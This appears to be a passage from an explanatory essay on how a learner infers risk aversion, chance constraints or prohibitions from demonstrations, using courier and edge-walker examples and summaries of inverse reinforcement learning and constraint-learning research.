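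The learner has no reason to try a safe path of 150 minutes, because every value of α predicts that the courier will take the ledge there, so the expected information gain is zero. But if the courier took the safe path, that would show that CVaR is the wrong model. A learner that chooses questions only to narrow down a parameter will tend to avoid the questions that could refute the whole family of models.

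Sloman and colleagues study a related problem they call active learning bias. When the model is wrong, questions chosen to be informative can be unrepresentative, and the fitted model then predicts worse than it would have after random questions. They illustrate this by fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line is a rough but usable approximation if the data cover the whole range, but it can be far off elsewhere if they come from only one part. With a model of the right shape, the same unrepresentative data do little harm.

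In the linear models analysed, the best sequence of questions doesn't depend on the answers, so surprising answers can't change what is asked next. The bias got worse as the model got further from the truth, and assuming noisier observations reduced it. A simulated experiment on learning preferences showed the same pattern.

Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when the agent's true attitude isn't among the learner's candidates. With chosen questions, the learner did poorly at first and then settled on the nearest candidate. With random questions, it never settled. They take this as a reason to prefer chosen questions. However, the true parameter was 0.24, halfway between the adjacent candidates 0.22 and 0.26. Not settling on either was arguably the better result, and it would have shown the user that something was missing from the candidates.

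A simple precaution is to ask some questions about situations where every member of the family predicts the same choice. The answers can't improve the estimate of α, but if the demonstrator chooses differently, they can show that the family doesn't fit and that estimating α was a mistake.

### How a wrong model of behaviour corrupts the reward

So far, the learner has known the reward. If it also has to infer the reward, a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator makes decisions can do more damage. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which wrong assumptions are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly.

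Very few errors in a learner's model of the demonstrator are harmless. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice or maximum causal entropy can safely be wrong only about how noisy the demonstrator is. If it assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, no error is harmless. None of these standard models includes risk aversion, so a learner that uses one for a risk-averse courier has no guarantee of ranking even the courier's own options correctly.

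Errors about the environment can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can lead to a very wrong reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and they can't guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which they describe the rewards as nearly orthogonal.

The ledge example shows how a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose the learner thinks the chance of a fall is 2%. Adding a bonus of 2 to every safe crossing and a penalty of 98 to every fall doesn't change the average reward, because 0.98 × 2 = 0.02 × 98. The learner therefore can't tell from the courier's choices whether the true reward includes these adjustments, even if both are a thousand times larger. But if the chance of a fall is really 2.1%, the larger adjustments lower the average value of the ledge by 100 instead of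 canceling out.

The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that such rewards exist but not that a learner will usually infer one. Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed policy can cause large errors, but they point out that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. They cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious when using IRL to infer preferences and should carefully check the rewards it produces.

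For the courier, this is a good reason to use outside information to set the penalty for a fall before comparing explanations. The learner then can't shift reward between falls and safe crossings to make up for a wrong probability. It still needs the right probability, because every entry in the CVaR column depends on it.

### Checks for data that someone else collected

Often the learner can't ask questions and has only a record, such as 250 deliveries from the past year. The learner can first look for natural variation in the conditions. Suppose roadworks lengthened the safe path from 14 minutes to 60 on five of the 250 days. The 245 ordinary days don't help to separate the explanations. On each of the other five, the courier's choice changes the odds between risk aversion and a chance constraint by a factor of nine, assuming the same 10% error rate. Three detours would therefore multiply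 the odds in favor of the chance constraint by 729.

However, natural changes tend to affect several things at once. Ice makes the ledge more slippery, but it may also slow travel on the safe path. The courier also has to know about the change. A courier who always takes the safe path may never find out that the city has repaired the ledge, and a learner that accounts for the repair could wrongly infer that the courier is obeying a ban.

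Held-out prediction is a useful test if the learner holds out situations and not just days. A random tenth of the record would contain 25 days and, on average, half a day of roadworks, so all three models would get nearly the same score. A better test would be to fit the models without the roadworks and then predict what the courier did during them. In the driving study by Singh and colleagues, the lead car behaved the same way during the test as during training, so a rule about distance could also have passed the test.

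Every explanation also needs the same noise model. Suppose the learner treats a ban as absolute but gives the risk-averse courier a 10% error rate. If all 250 trips are detours, their likelihood is 1 under the ban and 0.9²⁵⁰ under risk aversion, which favors the ban by a factor of more than 200 billion. That factor comes entirely from the difference in error rates, since both explanations predict a detour every day. Estimating one error rate from the data and using it for every explanation avoids this problem, and also keeps a single accidental ledge trip from ruling out the ban.

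Flexible models need a penalty, because a risk envelope with many sides can fit choices that have nothing to do with risk. Averaging over the possible parameter values, as we did for α and ψ, penalises flexibility automatically, because a model that could have fitted almost anything gives only a modest probability to what happened. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, under which an extra parameter is justified only if it raises the likelihood by a factor of at least the square root of the number of observations, about 16 for 250 deliveries.

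*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes a preference for a minimal set of constraints, which does something similar but only compares constraints with each other. Preferring simplicity can also mislead a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model together from the same data. Skalse and Abate cite a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner preferring the simplest combination will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit the data but get the demonstrator's preferences wrong. A penalty can stop a flexible model from being chosen just because it is flexible, but telling the models apart still requires an observation on which their predictions differ.

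Finally, the learner should find out what probabilities the demonstrator believed. A courier with a 1% limit who overestimates the chance of a fall tenfold will take the ledge in A and refuse it in B, C and D. These same choices produced the tie, so a demonstrator who looks mixed may be an ordinary one with bad information. The learner could ask the courier for an estimate, or show the courier the accident records and see whether the choices change.

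A single probability may not capture what the courier believes. Chen and colleagues describe the Ellsberg paradox, in which people can win $100 by drawing a ball of a particular colour. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer the urn with the known mix whether red or black wins, although no single belief about the other urn can justify both choices. So it makes sense to ask the courier for a range. If the courier answers "somewhere between 1% and 10%" and plans for the top of that range, the ledge route takes 20 minutes on average, and today's detour needs no further explanation.

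## What each explanation makes an agent do in new states

Suppose the learner starts making deliveries itself, in a town the courier never visited. A shortcut there runs down a flight of icy steps. It takes 10 minutes, with a 3% chance of a fall that adds 100 minutes, while the way round takes 14 minutes. Whether the learner takes the shortcut depends on what it inferred from the courier's behavior at the ledge.

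If the learner inferred risk aversion, it applies a way of weighing outcomes to the new state. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, it counts the steps as 40 minutes, so it goes round. This calculation requires both the probability of a fall and the time lost if one happens. If the learner instead inferred a chance constraint, it applies a limit of, say, 1% on the probability of falling. It also goes round, but it needs to know only the probability of a fall, not the time lost.

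A learner that inferred a prohibition brings a list of forbidden states. The list includes the ledge but not the steps, so the learner takes the steps. Counting the time lost to falls wouldn't change this choice, because the steps average 13 minutes. The learner doesn't need probabilities or losses to apply its list, but it does need to know which new states count as forbidden. A list of map squares from the old town doesn't apply in the new one. A feature such as "unfenced drop" carries over, but someone still has to decide whether icy steps count as one.

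Picking the right kind of explanation may not be enough, because two explanations of that kind can fit every demonstration and still make an agent choose differently in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli proved this for utilities.

### Keeping away from an edge

A walker passes one unfenced edge on each walk. At the closest point, the walker drifts sideways by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 m. To allow for this drift, the walker aims for a line 0.70 m from the edge. The walker goes over if the drift towards the edge is at least 0.70 / 0.3 = 2.33 standard deviations, which happens on 1% of walks.

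One learner records a forbidden strip 0.70 m wide. A second infers a limit of 1% per walk. For normally distributed drift, such a limit translates directly into a margin:

margin = z × σ

Here z is the number of standard deviations that the drift exceeds with probability ψ, so z is 2.33 when ψ is 1%. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) uses the same formula to plan where a vehicle should stop.

A third learner infers risk aversion. Suppose each metre further from the edge costs k minutes, because the ground is rougher there, and going over the edge loses L minutes. The walker then picks the margin m that minimises

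k × m + (L / α) × P(drift > m)

as long as the chance of going over is at most α. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, the best margin is 0.70 m if going over loses about 5.7 minutes, which would suit a low bank. All three learners now reproduce the demonstrations exactly. The table gives the margin each one keeps when something changes, followed by the chance of going over the edge per walk.

| Change | Forbidden strip | 1% limit | Risk-averse |
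|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 m; 1% | 0.70 m; 1% | 0.70 m; 1% |
| Drift doubles | 0.70 m; 12% | 1.40 m; 1% | 1.21 m; 2.2% |
| Drift halves | 0.70 m; under 0.001% | 0.35 m; 1% | 0.39 m; 0.4% |
| A metre costs 3 minutes | 0.70 m; 1% | 0.70 m; 1% | 0.54 m; 3.6% |
| A metre costs 6 seconds | 0.70 m; 1% | 0.70 m; 1% | 0.95 m; 0.08% |

If the drift doubles, perhaps because the learner is a less steady robot, the strip no longer protects it, and if the drift halves, the strip is twice as wide as it needs to be. The unneeded width can add steps, and it can also rule out a route entirely. A footbridge 1.2 m wide with a drop on each side has no room for two such strips, so the first learner refuses to cross it, even though a learner with halved drift walking down the middle would fall off about six times in 100,000 crossings.

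The risk-averse learner also widens its margin when the drift doubles, but it stops short of 1.40 m because the last few centimetres take more effort than the avoided falls are worth. Unlike the other two learners' margins, its margin depends on how hard it is to keep away from the edge. On rougher ground it walks closer to the edge and accepts more falls, and on easy ground it keeps further away than the demonstrator ever did.

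Which of these is right depends on the walker. If the walker's employer has a rule to stay 70 cm from the edge, the strip is correct, and a steady learner with a 1% limit would break the rule by walking at 35 cm.

A constraint can also limit how far past the edge the walker goes. *Learning-based distributionally robust motion control with Gaussian processes* (2020) limits the CVaR of a robot's distance outside its safe region. The walker's worst 1% of walks end about 10 cm past the edge on average, so a 10 cm limit at α = 0.01 would also explain the 0.70 m margin. When the drift doubles, this limit requires a margin of just over 1.5 m, more than the chance constraint does, because larger drifts also carry the walker further past the edge. This fits *CC-VPSTO* (2024), which describes CVaR constraints as generally more conservative because they account for tail events. But when the drift halves,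 the 10 cm limit requires only 0.30 m, less than the chance constraint's 0.35 m, because overshoots of a few centimetres add little to the CVaR.

### How people set their margins

The standard model of aimed movement resembles the risk-averse walker, but without the risk aversion. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* describes a person choosing the aim point with the highest expected gain, given normally distributed errors around that point. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*, a review of falls in older people, describes a test in which people reached for a target circle that partly overlapped a penalty circle. Their endpoints closely matched the best ones for their own variability, which is some evidence against fixed strips as a general account of human margins.

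It is less clear whether a risk attitude carries over from one situation to another. O'Brien and Ahmed (2015), in *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, asked 20 people to choose between pairs of targets with different widths and cash prizes. They based the widths on each person's measured scatter, so a given target gave everyone roughly the same chance of success. Participants made the choices for a seated arm movement and for a standing lean, first at ground level and then at the edge of a platform 0.8 m high.

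Risk attitudes shifted between the two movements and the two heights, and the shifts varied from person to person. A more general effect was that people leaning at height gave small probabilities more weight, as if taking the chance of a fall more seriously. So if a learner estimates α from someone's arm movements at a desk, there is little reason to expect the same α on a ledge.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had people move a cursor as close as they dared to the edge of a virtual cliff. People went closer than a risk-neutral model predicted, especially when they controlled the cursor by leaning. O'Brien and Ahmed suggest that people may misjudge their own variability when they lean. Such a misjudgment can distort the risk limit a learner infers from a margin. If the walker at the edge believes the drift is 0.2 m, a margin of 0.70 m seems to carry a risk of about 0.02%.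 A learner that uses the true drift of 0.3 m will infer a limit of 1%, roughly forty times what the walker meant to accept.

Caution can also show up in timing rather than in the margin. In *Keeping Safe*'s grasping experiment, people reached past either a fragile glass or a sturdy one. Their hands followed similar paths, but the movement took about 15 milliseconds longer with the fragile glass. A learner that records only positions would infer that fragility made no difference.

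### Learned constraints contain the demonstrator's dynamics

The strip went wrong because it combined where the edge is with how much the walker drifts. Qadri and colleagues argue that constraint inference normally produces this kind of combination. They prove that an optimal demonstrator behaves identically whether it avoids only the failure set or also every state from which failure is inevitable under the worst disturbance. They call the larger set the backward reachable tube. A car doing 100 km/h one metre from a tree hasn't hit it, so the car is outside the failure set but inside the tube.

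Their theorem goes further and proves that an idealised learner recovers the tube. It runs as follows.

1. The learner finds the reward-maximising policy with no constraint, which visits every state because of its entropy bonus.
2. The demonstrator has the same bonus, so it visits every state outside the tube. It never enters the tube, because it would then have to fail.
3. The learner fits the best possible classifier for telling the two policies' states apart. The score of a state s is

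c(s) = ln(unconstrained policy's visits to s / demonstrator's visits to s)

The demonstrator never visits the tube, so after a single round the score is infinite at every state inside it and finite everywhere else.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a demonstrator who eventually visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is hard to meet in practice, but demonstrations from several tasks can together cover the space if the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. The tube is also useful only if the disturbances have a maximum size. The walker's drift is normally distributed and has no maximum, so no position on the path is safe in the worst case.

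They then tested how close a real learner comes. A simulated car, described by its position and heading, had to reach various goals without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it around. The speed and turning commands ranged up to 1.5 in either direction in the agile version and up to 0.7 in the clumsy version. The researchers trained expert drivers with access to the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations from different starts and goals, and applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to the demonstrations. They computed the true tubes separately, on a grid of eight million cells.

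The clumsy car had a larger tube than the agile one. In plots, the learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The researchers argue that agile systems are common in this literature, which may be why people believe that these methods recover the failure set. They also report classification scores averaged over three training runs, and attribute the errors to places the demonstrations didn't cover. If the caption is right, though, those scores compare the learned sets with the obstacle itself, so the evidence that they match the tubes is mainly visual.

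The part about transfer is an argument without experimental support. If the learner infers a constraint from a clumsy car and applies it to an agile one, the agile car has to avoid many states it could easily escape, and in a tight space it may have no permitted route. A car that can swerve or stop instantly has a tube equal to the failure set, so a constraint learned from it won't make a clumsier car too cautious.

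Qadri and colleagues add that a constraint learned from a moderately agile car would still make a clumsy one too cautious, because the clumsy car would treat the learned tube as an obstacle and add a tube of its own around it. This doesn't follow from their assumption that the clumsy car's tube contains the more agile car's. From any state outside its own tube, the clumsy car can avoid failure forever, and while doing so it never enters that tube. It therefore never enters the smaller learned tube inside, so the learned constraint doesn't make it any more cautious.

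For example, suppose that from a certain speed a scooter needs 2 m to stop and a cargo bike needs 5 m. A bike that brakes in time for a wall always leaves enough room for a scooter to stop from the bike's current speed, so the constraint learned from scooters never makes the bike brake earlier. But if the learner records the scooter's 2 m as a strip that nothing may enter, regardless of speed, the margins add up and the bike has to start braking 7 m from the wall.

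A constraint learned from pedestrians transfers safely to a new vehicle, such as a bike, only if the vehicle plans ahead using its own dynamics. If the bike only checks whether its next position is forbidden, it can ride towards the wall at full speed until it is too late to brake.

A follow-up study supports the idea that the difference is hidden in agile systems. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used learned constraints to train safety filters, which correct a controller's commands when they would lead somewhere unsafe. One of their simulated robots could stop at any moment, so its tube was just the obstacle, and the learned constraint marked the obstacle correctly. It also marked distant areas as unsafe because the demonstrations had stayed near the obstacle. With the resulting filter, the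 robot never collided and reached its goal 81% of the time, compared with 86% for a filter trained on the true labels. A simulated quadcopter, which can't stop instantly, collided in 17% of runs with the filter trained on the learned constraint, compared with 1.5% with the filter trained on the true labels.

To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several demonstrators with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. If the tubes are nested, this gives the smallest one, which belongs to the most agile demonstrator, so how closely the result matches the failure set depends on how agile that demonstrator is. For the walker, the method would mean finding someone who hardly drifts and seeing how close to the edge they go.

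### Storing the rule apart from the margin

If the learner knows where the edge is, it can work out its own margin. Two methods estimate this margin from the robot's own errors. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) enlarges every obstacle by a distance based on the errors of the robot's motion model and the chosen probability limit, then uses an ordinary planner to find a path. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) learns a minimum distance from demonstrations and separately computes how far the robot could stray from its plan, using prediction errors on data held back from training.

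This works well if the learned distance reflects the hazard alone. If it already includes the demonstrator's allowance for drift, the robot will allow for drift twice. A robot as unsteady as the walker would add 0.70 m of its own to the 0.70 m strip and go over the edge less than twice in a million walks. On a path 2.5 m wide with a drop on each side, it wouldn't go at all, because it couldn't stay 1.40 m from both edges. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) warns more generally that overestimating risk can leave a planner with no feasible path, so the robot freezes.

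A learner might instead try to separate the task from the constraint when it first fits the demonstrations. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) is an early attempt. Its method learns one overall reward by IRL, then explains as much of the behaviour as it can with a task reward built from user-chosen features, such as the distance to the goal. The remainder becomes the constraint. In a new task, the learner combines it with a new task reward and rules out any step that scores worse than the worst step in the demonstrations.

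Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials. With new objects, its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's, which took the task reward as given. They explain that the other methods' constraints still contained parts of the original task, which conflicted with the new one. A real robot arm trained with the bar also carried a T-shaped object.

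The researchers made the problem easier by including the object's tilt in the state, since a 15° limit on tilt means the same thing for any object. For the edge walker, the remainder would be whatever the distance to the goal doesn't explain. That includes the margin, whether it came from a rule, a 1% limit or a dislike of falling. The method removes the task from the constraint, but it has no step that removes the demonstrator's drift or attitude to risk.

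*ILCL* gets a similar benefit from writing constraints as logical formulas about the order of events. In new simulated environments, its learned formulas led to violations in 7.8% of episodes on average, although they were worded differently from the true formulas.

A constraint stored as a penalty has the opposite weakness to a strip, since a large enough reward can outweigh it. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint will still block an action under any new rewards, provided the action is forbidden both where the learner watched and where it later acts. In four small grids, they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. Policies based on the learned penalties then broke the constraints, while those based on the learned constraints were safe and earned about as much as the expert.

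The proof doesn't cover limits that allow some violations, such as a cap on the average cost. Under such limits, changes in the dynamics can offset the cost of a forbidden action. Yue and colleagues still prefer a learned cost function to a penalty there, because changes in the reward alone don't weaken the cost function.

### No explanation is always the cautious one

None of the explanations is a safe default. A prohibition never trades safety for time, but the learner with a list still took the icy steps that the other two avoided. A prohibition can even make the learner take a more dangerous route. Suppose a railing makes the ledge safe, and a flood creates a 5% chance of an accident on the long path. The learner with a ban on the ledge has to take the flooded path, while the other two take the ledge.

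Neither risk aversion nor the chance constraint is always stricter than the other. Of these two, only the chance constraint keeps the learner off the ledge when the detour takes 60 minutes, and only risk aversion does when the fall is rare but terrible. For the walker near the edge, which of the two keeps the wider margin depends on how much the walker gives up for each extra metre of distance.

A user who wants the learner to err on the side of safety can't ensure that by choosing one explanation in advance. The learner has to compare the explanations in each new state.

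### Acting before the question is settled

The strictest way to do this is to keep every explanation that still fits and take the risky option only if all of them allow it. At the icy steps, two of the three explanations rule out the steps, so the learner goes around.

This can make deliveries slower. Once there is grit on the ledge, only a ban still rules it out, so a learner that can't exclude a ban takes the 14-minute path, which is 4 minutes slower than the ledge. If the ledge has no grit but the safe path takes 60 minutes, both the limit and the ban rule out the ledge, and the learner loses 50 minutes. Over 250 deliveries, the first detour adds about 17 hours and the second about 208.

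For comparison, in 250 trips along the ledge without grit, the courier would fall about five times and lose just over eight hours. The second detour is therefore worthwhile only if the courier really has a limit or a rule, or if each fall does harm beyond the 100 minutes lost.

The rule also protects the learner only against explanations still on its list, so a learner that has already settled on a ban will take the steps. It also needs at least one option that every explanation on the list allows. If roadworks close the safe path, the only such option may be to return the parcel to the depot.

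Kim and colleagues describe an even stricter approach by other researchers, which treats any behaviour absent from the demonstrations as unsafe. The learner may only mix the safe trajectories it has seen, so it takes the long path every day on the courier's old round and has no trajectories to mix in a new town.

The learner could instead average over the explanations, weighting each by its probability. But the explanations have no common scale. Under risk aversion, the ledge's risk can be expressed in minutes, while a ban only rules the ledge out. If the learner assigns an infinite penalty to breaking a ban, it will avoid the ledge as long as a ban has any probability, so averaging gives the same result as requiring agreement.

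If breaking a ban has a finite cost of V minutes, the learner takes the ledge when

(probability of a ban) × V < minutes saved

ignoring the small chance of a fall. With a 10% probability of a ban, saving 4 minutes justifies the ledge if V is below 40, and saving 50 minutes justifies it if V is below 500. The demonstrations can't supply V, because someone who obeys a rule never shows how much time would persuade them to break it. The user has to choose it, and that choice may matter more than the probabilities the learner worked so hard to estimate.

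Averaging is simpler within one explanation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a single estimate of a constraint may be inaccurate, and proposes a Bayesian method that works with many possible constraints. This helps only if the learner already knows there is a strip and is unsure how wide it is.

Asking the demonstrator often takes less time overall than either approach. Suppose a conversation takes 30 minutes and has a one-in-three chance of allowing the learner to use the ledge. With grit on the ledge, asking saves an average of 4/3 of a minute per delivery, which makes up for the 30 minutes after 23 deliveries. With the 60-minute detour, it takes only two deliveries. The learner can keep taking the safe path until it has an answer.

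The learner should ask about the situation it is in, for example, "Would you use the ledge now that there's grit on it?" O'Brien and Ahmed's results suggest that the same person might answer differently if asked about a different task or height. The learner could also ask for the reason. An answer such as "I never go near unfenced drops" would settle many future cases, including unforeseen ones, but only if it accurately describes what the courier does. The learner can check it against the courier's next choice at a drop where the risk is low and the detour is long.
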